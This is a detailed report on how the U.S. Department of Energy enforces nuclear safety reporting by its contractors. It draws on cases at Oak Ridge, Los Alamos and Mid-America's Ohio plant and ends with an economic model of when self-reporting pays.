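A contractor can ask the Office of Enforcement to examine how it finds, screens, reports and corrects noncompliances. In these regulatory program assistance reviews, two or three enforcement staff usually spend two or three days at the site. Before the visit, they read the contractor's procedures, NTS and occurrence reports, self-assessments and training material. At the site, they interview managers and staff and give the contractor feedback. The contractor does not have to follow their recommendations or reply to them.

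At the 2024 workshop, the Department of Energy listed common weaknesses in screening. Contractors overlook some sources of information, use screening criteria that are too narrow, or fail to consider all applicable standards. They write justifications for not identifying a noncompliance, and they miss repetitive or programmatic problems. In security, they confuse Category A and Category B incidents.

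These reviews can help a contractor that wants to report properly but has a poor process. They are much less likely to expose one that is hiding something, because the contractor has agreed to the visit and typically gets about two months' notice. The office completed eight reviews in 2000 and only one in fiscal 2025.

### Yearly counts of reports and outcomes

NTS reports on nuclear safety rose every year from 86 in 1996 to 264 in 2000, according to the Department of Energy. In 2000 enforcement staff also reviewed 627 issues that contractors had not reported to the NTS. The staff were still checking whether the nuclear safety rules applied to these issues, so some may not have been failures to report. Both figures fell in 2001, when the department counted 236 self-reports and reviewed 469 unreported issues.

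In 2000, the Department of Energy issued nine Notices of Violation and three consent orders, with fines and payments totaling $1,916,250. It waived $137,500 of that under the exemption for certain nonprofit contractors. In 1999, it had issued ten notices with penalties of $1,072,500. More than half of the 2000 total came from a single fine of $1,045,000 at the Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, so the increase need not mean that contractors in general did worse.

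Recent figures cover enforcement outcomes more fully than NTS reports. Holman and Miller, in *Fall EFCOG Joint QA/ISM/CAS Meeting*, counted 15 enforcement cases closed in fiscal 2024 across nuclear safety, worker safety and security. The Department of Energy's enforcement summary for fiscal 2025 doesn't give the number of NTS reports, so readers can't calculate from it what share led to action. Of that year's 18 outcomes, 12 concerned worker safety and four information security. The other two were nuclear safety letters, one to a Hanford contractor over a series of events that exposed workers to hazards, and one to a Savannah River contractor after an employee knowingly added chemicals to a tank without following the required procedure.

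The department counts each contractor separately, and the 18 outcomes came from 13 underlying matters. One injury at Oak Ridge led to a notice, a consent order and an enforcement letter, each to a different company. The same injury led to another document in fiscal 2026, the Department of Energy's *Final Notice of Violation, Engert, LLC* (2026), so it could be counted in two fiscal years.

The Department of Energy announced at least two nuclear safety enforcement outcomes in fiscal 2026. *Final Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2026) concerned deficiencies between 2019 and 2022. *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026) criticised how Los Alamos excluded sealed radioactive sources when categorising its facilities by hazard. The department also continued to bring worker safety cases, including *Preliminary Notice of Violation, Savannah River Nuclear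 Solutions, LLC* (2026), which followed a thumb amputation.

There were 21 nuclear safety outcomes in 2000, including nine enforcement letters, and two in fiscal 2025. The drop is weak evidence that the sites became much safer, because the office had lost staff by 2025 and also sent field managers six advisory notes about contractors' nuclear safety and radiation control programmes, which don't count as outcomes. That same year, its parent office was still finding weaknesses in quality assurance and in how contractors handled safety problems.

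The number of reports is just as ambiguous. A contractor may file many because its site is unsafe or because it has honest managers and a good screening process, and it may file few because it has little to report or because it isn't looking. The last explanation is plausible, because the department's assessment of nine contractors between fiscal 2019 and 2023 found that they did not fully identify their safety issues, according to ExecutiveGov's *Assessment of Energy Department Contractors Reveals Weaknesses in Safety Issue Management*. The rise in reports in the late 1990s was probably due in part to contractors learning how a new system worked, but the totals cannot show how large that effect was.

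The programme's earliest results have the same problem. From late 1995 through 1996, the Department of Energy received more than 100 NTS reports and took seven enforcement actions. None of the seven concerned a noncompliance that the contractor had found and reported on its own initiative and promptly corrected. This gave contractors reason to think reporting was safe, but the result would have been the same if they had reported their smaller faults and kept quiet about the serious ones. To find out whether that happened, someone has to check the contractors' reporting independently, as auditors did at Oak Ridge.

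## Oak Ridge: what auditors found when they checked the reporting

On 13 February 1997 a welding accident at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, fatally burned a worker in a building where radioactive material had contaminated the equipment. The contractor, Lockheed Martin Energy Systems, decided the death did not involve the nuclear safety rules and recorded no noncompliance in the NTS or its own tracking system. The Department of Energy's Inspector General, who is independent of the offices that run the sites, used the accident to test whether the contractor was reporting what it should.

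In February and March 1998, inspectors from the DOE Office of Inspector General interviewed officials and compared the permits for this one job with the findings of the department's accident investigators. Their report, *Reporting at Oak Ridge of Potential Noncompliances With DOE Price-Anderson Amendments Act* (1999), identified four potential noncompliances, none of which the contractor had reported. The inspectors did not sample the contractor's records, so they could not estimate what share of its noncompliances went unreported.

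### What the contractor left out

The four potential noncompliances all happened on the day of the accident:

- **Fire watch.** The contractor's own standard required a named person to watch for fire. The permit named nobody, and nobody was watching.
- **Inspection.** A supervisor signed to confirm that he had inspected the work area and that all precautions were in place. He had not been there that day before the accident.
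- **Chemical hazards.** The permit called for a check for chemical hazards, but nobody told the staff who would have carried it out.
- **Clothing.** The welder wore ordinary work coveralls under two sets of protective ones, which the site's radiation protection manual advised against.

The clothing lapse appeared to violate the radiation protection rule, and the other three lapses appeared to violate the quality assurance rule. Enforcement staff told the inspectors that all four should at least have been recorded in the contractor's own tracking system. That system still had no entry for them in May 1998, fifteen months after the death.

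In June 1997, an official at the contractor had screened the accident by completing a guide with 19 yes-or-no questions. The official answered yes when asked whether the building held enough radioactive material to be a hazard, but no to two questions about whether anyone had violated nuclear or radiation safety procedures. The official wrote that the accident concerned personnel safety and not nuclear safety.

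This was wrong, because the quality assurance rule requires people in a nuclear facility to follow approved procedures, whatever kind of accident results when they don't. But the mistake was understandable. The controls that failed were mostly ordinary welding precautions, the plant was no longer operating, and the worker died of burns. The department's own accident board had described the same breaches of procedure in April 1997 without recognising them as potential nuclear safety violations.

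The contractor also thought it had the regulator's agreement, and wrote on its form that enforcement staff had informally concurred. The enforcement director told the inspectors that he had probably taken a call in which the contractor described an industrial fire, and had probably replied that he saw no violation. He had often given advice by phone in the programme's first year to help get it started, but callers left out important facts and he had since become much more guarded. When he saw the completed form, he said the contractor should have answered yes to both questions.

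The inspectors did not find that the contractor had hidden anything, and the department already knew how the welder had died. But the contractor had little to gain from reporting the violations. Because an accident had revealed them, it could expect little or no credit for finding them, and calling them nuclear safety violations would have exposed it to a fine. The form would not show whether a contractor had failed to label them that way by mistake or to avoid the fine.

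Four of the Inspector General's five recommendations concerned the department's own accident investigations. The Inspector General recommended that accident boards consider whether broken procedures were also nuclear safety noncompliances, tell the contractor promptly if so, and include the facts in their reports. The Inspector General also recommended that the department send the relevant accident reports to the enforcement office. The fifth recommendation was that the Oak Ridge field office make sure its contractors reported noncompliances.

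The department agreed to all five. It promised to revise its guide and training for accident investigators by 30 January 1999. The Oak Ridge office told its main contractors that it would view active reporting favourably and treat a lack of it as "negative contract performance". This gave contractors a reason to report apart from fines, although the office did not say how much money, if any, depended on their reporting.

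### Which facilities the rules covered

GAO cited the Oak Ridge inspection in June 1999 as evidence that contractors' reporting might vary between sites. Its own audit of the whole enforcement programme found that the department's field offices disagreed even about which facilities had to follow the quality assurance rule. That rule covered most of the lapses in the welder's case.

For example, Savannah River and Hanford both had old weapons reactors that were no longer running but still contained radioactive material. Savannah River classified its reactors as nuclear facilities, which put them under the rule, while Hanford did not. Two senior officials at headquarters told GAO that the rule should apply at both sites.

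The department had caused much of the confusion. It had published a notice that it was considering excluding the least hazardous nuclear facilities from the rule, and some field offices apparently relied on the notice to exclude theirs. The department later clarified the rule but did not check that field offices followed the clarification. Enforcement staff suspected that some contractors had used the confusion to avoid accountability. By then, field offices had placed about 560 facilities under the rule, and nobody knew how many more belonged there. A contractor has nothing to report under the rule for a building that is wrongly excluded, so even a perfect screening process would miss violations there.

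GAO also criticised the department for leaving nine of its 11 planned rules unfinished and for not collecting some of its fines. The department had proposed $1.8 million in penalties since 1996 but waived about $605,000 under the nonprofit exemption.

The Livermore laboratory shows why GAO doubted that fee cuts could replace those fines. In fiscal 1998 the University of California received 96 percent of the $6.4 million fee available for running the laboratory. That year the department also assessed and waived $313,125 in penalties for nuclear safety violations there. Under the following year's agreement, the university could lose at most $252,000 for unsatisfactory performance on health and safety.

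The department generally agreed with GAO's conclusions. It set out a plan for finishing the rules and said it would clarify which facilities the quality assurance rule covered. It said the decision about the exemption belonged to Congress. GAO pointed out that the department had created part of the exemption in 1993 and could end that part without waiting for Congress.

### Two reviews of the national laboratory

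In June 2001 the Office of Enforcement spent three days examining how Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported noncompliances, and it returned for two days in December 2005. The laboratory is on the same reservation as the building where the welder died, but a different contractor, UT-Battelle, had run it since April 2000. The reviews therefore show how UT-Battelle's reporting changed over four years under the same regulator, but not whether Lockheed Martin Energy Systems improved.

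The enforcement staff later called the results of their 2001 visit "favorable", but their report at the time was more critical. In the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Price-Anderson Amendments Act Program Review* (2001), they praised the laboratory's training and experienced staff. But they found that a checklist used across the laboratory could exclude nearly every problem that did not involve nuclear material or affect the terms on which a facility was allowed to operate. They wrote that continued use of the checklist "undermines the credibility" of the laboratory's reporting, and warned that the laboratory could lose credit in a future case.

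The laboratory's divisions had passed on 129 potential noncompliances to the central staff in the previous year. About 40 percent were still open because the central staff needed more information to decide whether to report them, although in some cases nobody had updated the database. Some divisions had failed to review or pass on reports of radiological events at all. The reviewers also checked four cases in which workers had been contaminated badly enough to need a test for radioactive material in the body. One worker had the test after 17 days and another after a month. The other two never had it, and the laboratory had no record of anyone deciding that they didn't need it.

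By December 2005 the laboratory was screening more than 3,000 issues a year. The enforcement staff found that most of the decisions they sampled were correct, and they judged the programme effective and better than in 2001. The table shows that the improvement was uneven. It draws on both reviews, including the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Amendments Act Program Review* (2006).

| Part of the process | June 2001 | December 2005 |
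|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Could exclude most problems in support work | Still omitted many sections of the nuclear safety rules |
| Screening | Varied widely between divisions | Mostly correct, but with inconsistent records |
| Looking for trends | Relied heavily on staff remembering past cases | Still not routine across the laboratory |
| Completing corrections | Rarely missed a target date | 26 NTS reports open, some for several years |

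The checklist is the most surprising item, since the Office of Enforcement had singled it out in 2001 and threatened consequences. The laboratory may have thought it less urgent because its training and procedures told staff to screen more widely than the checklist did. The remaining errors were also familiar. One worker had missed a deadline for radiation safety retraining, and the laboratory decided this was not a noncompliance because the worker had not entered a controlled area in the meantime. Three contamination reports also had titles that suggested noncompliances, but the laboratory had decided otherwise and could no longer find the reports, which were only a year old.

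The laboratory filed 18 NTS reports in fiscal 2005. It had found nine of the problems through its own assessments, and accidents or other events revealed four more. An inspection by another Department of Energy office found the other five, and the enforcement staff thought the laboratory could have found those itself. The laboratory's independent oversight group had only one full-time employee, its leader.

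UT-Battelle told the enforcement staff in 2005 that it would begin checking its divisions' screening in 2006, and that a new system for managing safety problems would make laboratory-wide trends easier to see. But the draft system left out reports of radiological events, and that omission would have made some trends harder to see.

### What the reviews did not catch

The laboratory had two enforcement cases in these years. The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2004) followed an October 2003 spill of contaminated water from a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling radioactive material. Staff had noticed as early as 2000 that the cell drained slowly, but nobody had filed a request to have it checked. A technician and a supervisor tried to clean up the spill with an ordinary shop vacuum without having measured the alpha radiation,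 and both received small doses. The department fined UT-Battelle $55,000, half the base penalty for two Level II violations. It gave full credit for correcting the problem but none for finding it, because the spill had revealed it.

The other case was about radioactive material stored in the wrong places. Once a facility holds more than a set amount, the contractor must analyse the hazards and get the department's approval for its safety controls. UT-Battelle had exceeded that amount in two buildings and an outdoor area without doing either. One building had been over the limit since November 2000 and the other since the company's contract began. When enforcement staff visited in June 2001 to review how the laboratory handled the problems it identified, both buildings were already in violation and the laboratory had not identified the problem.

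UT-Battelle had several chances to find the problem. A new rule required it to submit a safety analysis for such facilities by April 2003, and the department had penalised contractors for similar failures at Los Alamos in 2002 and elsewhere at Oak Ridge in 2003. UT-Battelle found one overfilled building in 2004 but missed the other because it at first checked only one division's waste storage areas. In 2005, a broader review by an outside company identified more facilities with potential problems.

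The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2005) proposed a fine of $110,000 for three Level II violations, down from $165,000 without credit. The department halved the fine for two of them because UT-Battelle had corrected the problems thoroughly. It gave no credit for finding the problem, because UT-Battelle had found it too late. The investigation took place between the two reviews of the laboratory's reporting, but the department issued the notice on 16 December 2005, two days after the second visit ended.

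UT-Battelle thus received no credit for finding any of the five violations in these two cases. However, it had itself found half of the faults it reported to the NTS in fiscal 2005, and penalty notices leave out most of the problems that contractors report and correct early. Bechtel Jacobs, Oak Ridge's clean-up contractor at the time, did worse in the same year. The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2005) proposed fining the company $247,500 after one event during transport and another that contaminated workers.

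### Workers who speak up

Several of these problems began with a fault that a worker knew about but the contractor's managers did not act on, such as the slow drain. A contractor can discourage workers from reporting faults by ignoring or punishing those who do.

In 1999, the department declared its rule against retaliation a nuclear safety regulation, which allowed it to fine contractors that broke the rule. In June 2005, the Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2005) proposed fining Safety and Ecology Corporation $55,000 under this rule over the treatment of an employee at its Portsmouth site.

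In July 2016 GAO reported that the Department of Energy had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years. In 2013 the department had concluded that it lacked the authority to penalise retaliation over nuclear safety, although it had done so before. GAO also found that the department had not defined what counts as evidence of a "chilled" workplace, where employees keep quiet because they expect trouble if they raise a concern. The department judged how open a workplace was largely from the contractor's own assessment. The employee concerns manager whom Savannah River Nuclear Solutions fired in 2015 had been giving GAO information for this audit. At the end of 2016 the department amended its rules to make clear that it could fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety.

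A recent case at Oak Ridge shows how a contractor can discourage a worker from reporting. In October 2022, Patricia Sexton, an equipment operator at the site's landfills, and several coworkers met the chief executive of the clean-up contractor, United Cleanup Oak Ridge (UCOR). According to *DOE Celebrated Its Nuclear Cleanup Contractor's Safety Record* (Bureaucracy Times blog, 2026), Sexton complained that the landfill had no water truck available to keep down dust. She also questioned UCOR's safety cards, which workers could use to report hazards voluntarily. She said she would keep working safely but would stop filling in the cards if management did not fix the problems they described.

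Two days later, UCOR gave Sexton a last-chance warning for refusing to follow safety protocols. It had not interviewed her first, and she had no earlier disciplinary record. On 29 October 2026 Christal Key, a judge at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), ruled that the warning was unlawful and that UCOR had also illegally transferred, suspended and fired employees who challenged management.

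The ruling is not final, and the docket in NLRB's *United Cleanup Oak Ridge LLC* (2023) shows that the case went to the full board on the day of the decision and remains open. It is also a ruling on labour law, and the judge did not find that UCOR had broken nuclear safety rules or falsified its safety record. Dust at a landfill is not obviously a nuclear safety concern. Still, workers elsewhere on the site could reasonably take the warning as a sign of what happens if they criticise the reporting system. They would also have waited a long time to learn that the warning was unlawful, since the first charge in NLRB's *United Cleanup Oak Ridge LLC* (2022) dates from December 2022.

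Nine days before the ruling, the Department of Energy had praised UCOR for more than 1.3 million hours of safe work in fiscal 2026. The praise doesn't contradict the ruling, because most of the disputed discipline took place between October 2022 and April 2023. But hours worked without an injury are a poor measure of whether employees feel able to report a hazard, because a site where workers are afraid to report injuries could also have a high total.

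### No standard for judging contractors' own checks

The department asks its contractors to run assurance systems to assess their own work and to record and correct problems. Noncompliances reported to the NTS are often found through these systems. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), published in August, examined how the department's clean-up office judged the systems of three contractors, at Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos, but did not cover Oak Ridge.

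The field offices at Hanford and Idaho had declared their contractors' systems effective, while the Los Alamos office had not reached a conclusion. None of the three offices had defined "effective" or set criteria for it. At Hanford, the contractor's own review found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of 33 sampled issues from its two most serious categories. At Los Alamos, a review that the contractor commissioned found that staff were reluctant to enter problems in the system and that managers pressed them to rate problems as minor.

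An example from Idaho shows why the missing definition matters. The contractor there recorded 15 radiological events in eight months, most of them in routine work, including failures to wear radiation monitors. An official pointed out that the system had worked because it revealed the trend, but had also failed because it took 15 events to do so. The contractor said it had reported them to the NTS, but the clean-up office's headquarters had not heard of them.

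GAO also gave figures from the department's 2024 assessment of nine contractors, the best available evidence on how often contractors misclassify problems. In a representative sample of about 4,000 issues, the contractors had managed a quarter inadequately. Four contractors had recorded hundreds of nuclear safety noncompliances and deficiencies as suggestions, lessons learned or optional improvements, and then acted late or not at all. The quarter includes failures other than misclassification, so it is not a rate of unreported violations. But a contractor that records a violation as a suggestion is unlikely to send it to the NTS. The welder's case, 27 years earlier, involved much the same mistake on a far smaller scale.

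The contracts gave the companies little reason to improve their assurance systems. GAO found no evidence that any of the three had lost part of its fee because of a weak system in fiscal 2022 to 2024. In 2023 the department credited the Los Alamos contractor with improved participation in its system, although the contractor's own review that year found that managers had not adequately embraced it. GAO warned that contractors might underreport risks or overstate progress. Tying fees to having few serious problems could make this worse, because contractors would have a reason to rate serious problems as minor.

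The clean-up office expects to rely more on these systems because it is short of staff. Its workforce fell from 1,272 in fiscal 2023 to 856 in fiscal 2025, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026). Its headquarters has not done its planned assessments of field offices since 2020, although it has done narrower checks, such as those required before a nuclear facility starts up.

The department agreed to all four of GAO's recommendations. It promised specific criteria for judging the systems, standard terms and measures, assessments of the field offices' oversight, and a review of what its contracts require. In 2022 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, had already reported that the department had no consistent criteria for judging assurance systems, and the department agreed that it should develop some. But in January 2026, officials at the clean-up office's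 headquarters told GAO they knew of no concrete steps to do so.

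## Los Alamos and Paducah: how recent cases were decided

Triad National Security, led by Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California, runs the laboratory at Los Alamos. It is a different company from the clean-up contractor that GAO examined there. Between May 2023 and July 2026, Triad received at least two preliminary notices of violation and two enforcement letters over nuclear safety, none of which carried a fine. In January 2026, the Department of Energy imposed three full base penalties on another contractor, Mid-America Conversion Services.

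### Two notices to Triad and no fine

Four incidents at the laboratory's Plutonium Facility in 2021 led to the first notice. *Triad Hit By DOE With Preliminary Notice Of Violation* (O'Neill, 2023) gives their dates. On 11 February the fissionable material in one area exceeded the limit meant to prevent an accidental chain reaction. On 3 March a glove failed and contamination reached the skin of three workers. On 31 March an overfilled water bath flooded a vault containing fissionable material. On 19 July a water tank overflowed into the ventilation system for several rooms and their gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. Flooding is a particular worry around fissionable material because water can make a chain reaction easier to start.

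The National Nuclear Security Administration issued its *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2023) on 24 May 2023, 22 months after the last incident. It covered five Severity Level II violations, two of them for how Triad had analysed and corrected its problems. The agency complained that Triad's analyses "routinely focus on human errors" and neglect the conditions that make errors more likely, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *NNSA cites Los Alamos National Laboratory for multiple "serious" plutonium safety violations* (2023). The group is a local critic of plans to make plutonium warhead cores at the laboratory.

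The NNSA proposed no fine because it had already cut Triad's fee for fiscal 2021. Its administrator told Triad that the agency had withheld $1.4 million "in part" for these incidents, according to ExchangeMonitor's *LANL contractor cited by NNSA for series of plutonium facility safety violations* (2023). Triad still earned $46.7 million of a possible $50 million. Five Level II violations carry base penalties totaling $655,000 at today's rates. The fee cut was about twice that amount, although part of it was for other matters.

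Five months later, on 18 October, the National Nuclear Security Administration issued Triad another *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2023), after radioactive material escaped from a glovebox system at the Plutonium Facility on 7 January 2022. This notice also covered five Level II violations, and the agency again proposed no fine because it had substantially reduced Triad's fee, this time for fiscal 2022. Between the two notices, the Department of Energy (2023) sent Triad an enforcement letter about four employees who had received unplanned radiation doses at the laboratory's neutron science centre in August 2022.

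The credit for reporting could not save Triad any money in these cases because there was no fine to reduce. The officials who set the fee may have judged Triad more favorably for reporting, but Triad had no schedule showing how much a report would save it, as it would have had with a fine. A fee cut may well discourage accidents more than a fine does because it is bigger, but it does less to encourage reporting if the contractor expects to lose the same amount whether or not it reports.

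### A report filed 198 days after the event

Triad also tests small spacecraft heaters, which are warmed by capsules of plutonium-238, in a building that may hold only a limited amount of radioactive material. The capsules did not count towards the limit because the department lets contractors exclude sealed sources that meet certain transport standards. On 8 May 2024 a worker taking a heater apart after a test found a graphite-like powder on one glove, and a scan showed that the powder was radioactive. If a capsule had leaked, its contents would have counted towards the limit and put the building over it.

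The dates in the table come from the Department of Energy's notice of investigation to Triad (2025) and its enforcement letter ending the case (2026).

| Date | What happened | Days after the event |
|---|---|---:|
| 8 May 2024 | The worker found the contamination | 0 |
| 14 May 2024 | Triad recognised that the capsules might no longer qualify as sealed | 6 |
| 23 September 2024 | Triad completed its analysis of the causes | 138 |
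| 22 November 2024 | Triad reported the matter to the NTS | 198 |
| 5 August 2025 | The department opened an investigation | 454 |
| 15 September 2025 | Triad reported the results of cutting up and testing the capsules | 495 |
| 29 July 2026 | The department issued an enforcement letter | 812 |

Whether the NTS report was prompt depends on when Triad determined that it had a noncompliance, because the 20 days for filing run from then. Triad met that guideline only if it made the determination on or after 2 November 2024, almost six months after the event. A late determination would be partly defensible, because nobody knew in May whether a capsule had leaked, and Triad eventually concluded that none had. But Triad cannot have been waiting for that conclusion, since it filed its report almost ten months before it finished the tests.

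Triad did not need to finish investigating before it filed, and it knew within six days that the building might be over its limit, which is one of the reporting thresholds. Even counting from the day it finished analyzing the causes, Triad took 60 days to report, which is hard to call prompt. The enforcement staff did not comment on the delay in their letter, and because there was no fine, they did not need to decide whether the delay would have disqualified Triad from the credit.

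The delay probably would not have cost Triad much. The powder on the worker's glove had revealed the problem, so Triad could expect little or no credit for finding it, however quickly it filed. The department was also slow, opening its investigation 256 days after the report, long past its 60-day guideline.

Triad reported faster in a more recent worker safety case, but still took 93 days. An electrical arc flash injured someone at a well facility on 25 February 2026, and Triad reported it to the NTS on 29 May. The Department of Energy (2026) opened an investigation on 20 August. Two cases are too few to show how quickly Triad usually reports.

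### What the July 2026 letter settled

The enforcement letter was about how Triad had left the capsules out of its calculation of how much radioactive material the building held. Triad treated them as sealed sources for that calculation, but not when it decided which sources needed a leak check every six months. Triad checked the capsules whenever it moved them, which reduced the immediate danger, but a capsule left in storage could have gone unchecked for a long time.

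The department found other gaps. Triad had no procedure for a leaking source in that building, so it took six days to recognise that a leak might have changed the building's hazard category. It had not worked out how long the capsules would last. It later estimated that helium build-up might threaten them after about 15 years, but had not put this in its compliance documents. It also relied on a certificate for transport accidents without properly explaining why the capsules would survive the vibration, vacuum and temperature swings of its own tests.

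Triad never updated its analysis of the causes after testing the capsules, and the department doubted that Triad's corrections would prevent a recurrence. The NNSA had made a similar complaint about Triad's analyses three years earlier. If the department had proposed a fine, it might also have reduced Triad's credit for correction because of the weak analysis.

The department decided not to take further enforcement action "at this time", which ends the investigation of the May 2024 contamination unless something new turns up. The decision did not end a second investigation, which the Department of Energy (2025) opened on 10 September 2025. That investigation covers a series of incidents between August 2023 and June 2025 that contaminated workers in Technical Area 55, the part of the laboratory that includes the Plutonium Facility. The July 2026 letter covers a single event in a different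 building, and the department did not mention the series in it.

Triad had filed six NTS reports about "some of these" contaminations, the first in May 2024 and the last in April 2025. Three are dated between 31 July and 9 August 2024. The other contaminations may have fallen below the reporting thresholds, or Triad may have found that they broke no rule. But together they might count as a repetitive problem, so the investigators have good reason to look at the contaminations Triad didn't report as well as those it did.

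The department's page for the case, *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Triad National Security, LLC* (2025), gave no outcome in June 2026, and the department does not appear to have announced one by late August. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) describes further contamination in April 2026, when a bag of radioactive waste broke open in a corridor of the Plutonium Facility and contaminated several workers' protective equipment.

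### Mid-America's overdue crane

Mid-America Conversion Services has run plants near Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, that treat depleted uranium hexafluoride, a by-product of uranium enrichment. Its nuclear safety case concerned only the Ohio plant. A separate worker safety case concerned a worker's exposure to toluene, a solvent, at the Paducah plant. The Department of Energy formally began that case with its *Preliminary Notices of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC, and Omni Services, Inc* (2025) and issued a final notice to Mid-America in December 2025.

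The Ohio case began when people whom the Department of Energy did not identify alleged that the company planned work badly, analysed hazards and accidents poorly and used unqualified workers. After investigating, the department proposed a fine of $382,500 on 20 February 2024 for three Level II violations (Department of Energy, 2024).

The first violation involved a crane whose monthly and annual inspections were scheduled for the morning of Wednesday 22 September 2021. The company had planned several jobs with the crane for that night, but managers moved them up to Monday night to finish sooner. The crane was already overdue for inspection on Monday, and the crew went ahead with the jobs, which included lifts of up to 14.5 tonnes.

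The second violation was about training. At least five times, workers transferred hydrofluoric acid with nobody present who was qualified as the operator for that job. The operator's task is to get the transfer stopped if the acid leaks. A maintenance supervisor who had not finished qualifying also signed off on tests of the acid vapour detectors. The department's project office, not the company, discovered this during a review before the plant restarted.

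The third violation was Mid-America's failure to find out why the crane incident had happened. The company blamed the crew. As one of its corrections, it told workers to take an overdue crane out of service when they filled in a checklist, but the crew had skipped that same checklist.

Mid-America contested all three violations in April 2024. It argued that its employees had ignored good training and procedures on one occasion, that nobody was hurt, and that its supervisors knew enough to oversee the acid transfers. It asked the department to withdraw the violations or lower them to Level III. It also asked for credit because it had discovered the misuse of the crane within a day and assigned eleven people to investigate.

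The Department of Energy took almost 21 months to reply. Its *Final Notice of Violation* (2026), issued on 15 January, answered that a whole team had failed, including managers, and that a Level II violation does not require anyone to be hurt. The department refused the company credit for finding the crane violation because the use of the crane was only "a symptom", and the violation was the weak management behind it, which the company had not found. It refused credit for correction because the company had not dealt with those management weaknesses.

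Whether a contractor deserves credit here depends largely on how broadly the department describes the violation. If the violation was using an overdue crane, Mid-America found it the next day and had a fair claim to some credit, although the crane had already been used. If the violation was poor management, the company missed it. The department has a good reason for describing the violation broadly, because a contractor could otherwise collect credit for reporting small faults without fixing their causes. But an investigator can find a management weakness behind almost any mistake, so a contractor that reports a mistake in good faith cannot be sure that the department won't later treat it as a symptom of something the contractor should have found.

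This case is a poor test of that worry, however, because Mid-America kept denying the wider problem after the department had described it. The company had also recorded the crane incident in its own system, and the department did not mention any NTS report of the violations it cited.

In response to the reply, the department dropped from its final notice the claim that the acid transfers needed two qualified workers in the field. It kept all three violations at Level II. It raised the fine for each violation from $127,500 to $131,000, in line with the inflation increase in the base penalty. The total was $393,000.

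The department could have applied the full 50 percent surcharge for poor correction, which would have raised the total to $589,500. It does not appear to have published whether the company accepted or contested the fine.

### How often credit was available

Four of the five decided cases, the two notices and two letters to Triad, had no fine for credit to reduce. In the fifth, the final notice to Mid-America, credit would have reduced the fine, but the department refused it for all three violations.

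Events also revealed most of the problems at Los Alamos. Once a glove had failed, a vault had flooded and workers had received radiation doses, Triad had little chance of credit for finding the underlying faults. The excess fissionable material of February 2021 may have been an exception, since a routine check could have caught it before any harm was done. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2024) cited the contractor at the Y-12 weapons plant for one Level I and six Level II violations, after the demolition of an old machine went ahead in April 2023 with no documented controls against an accidental chain reaction. A reviewer could likewise have noticed that the controls were missing from the plans before the work started.

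Most faults that contractors find and correct early never lead to a published case, so one can't conclude from the published cases that the department almost never gives the credit. To judge how well the credit works, one would need to know how many serious faults contractors reported before an event and what the department did about them.

The cases also don't show that the department was easier on Triad than on Mid-America. Triad lost part of its fee, and the department mentioned no such cut when it fined Mid-America. The open investigation in Technical Area 55 might allow a better comparison. If the NNSA proposes a fine, it will have to decide how much credit to give Triad for its six reports. If it cuts the fee again and waives the fine, Triad still won't know how much money its reports saved.

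## When a reduced penalty makes reporting pay

Triad could not calculate what its reports were worth, because the department cut its fee instead of fining it. When the penalty is a fine, a contractor can at least try to calculate whether reporting will save it money. Economists have studied the choice between reporting a violation and staying silent since the early 1990s, mostly for pollution. They have worked out how large a credit must be to make reporting worthwhile, and why a credit that gets firms to report the violations they know about may not get them to look for others.

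### Charging the expected fine

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) starts with an authority that checks only some of the people it regulates. A violator's expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the fine is $262,000 and the chance is 40 percent, the expected fine is $104,800. Suppose the authority offers to charge exactly $104,800 to anyone who reports. Violators pay the same on average whether or not they report, so they break the rule as often as before, but the authority no longer has to check the ones who have reported. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, because they can make a certain payment instead of risking the full fine.

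The saving from self-reporting depends on how the authority works. The authority has to process every report and collect every fine, not just deal with the violators it catches, so self-reporting can lose money if checks are cheap or rare. It also saves little where officers watch everyone at once. For example, the roads would need just as many police even if some drivers confessed to speeding. The Department of Energy keeps field offices at its sites whatever its contractors report, so its saving probably comes mainly from shorter investigations.

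According to *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005), Malik (1993) added that self-reporting reduces the cost of punishment. When firms report, the authority punishes more violations in total but has to uncover fewer itself. A firm that has admitted a violation is also less likely to fight the fine, and the authority needs less evidence against it.

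Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, considered harm that firms can still clean up. In his model, firms that stay silent clean up only if the authority catches them. If it catches one in five, the other four never clean up. This argument for encouraging reports is weaker for a fault like the disconnected wire in Idaho, which a contractor can repair without telling anyone. Even then, a report can prompt other sites to check their own wiring.

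### The reporting condition

Kaplow and Shavell's rule is that violators report if the fine for reporting is no more than the expected fine for silence. A nuclear contractor has other costs to consider, so the comparison needs five quantities:

- **F** is the ordinary fine for the violation.
- **c** is the credit for reporting, as a share of the fine. A 50 percent credit means c = 0.5.
- **D** is the cost of disclosure.
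- **p** is the detection probability if the contractor stays silent.
- **H** is the fine if the authority finds that the contractor concealed the violation.

A contractor that reports pays the reduced fine and the cost of disclosure, or (1 − c)F + D. A contractor that stays silent pays nothing if the authority never finds out. If the authority does find out, the contractor pays H, and it also pays D, since the investigation and the delay come anyway. Its expected cost is therefore p(H + D). Reporting pays when

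(1 − c)F + D ≤ p(H + D).

Dividing both sides by H + D gives the lowest detection probability at which a contractor would report:

p ≥ [(1 − c)F + D] / (H + D).

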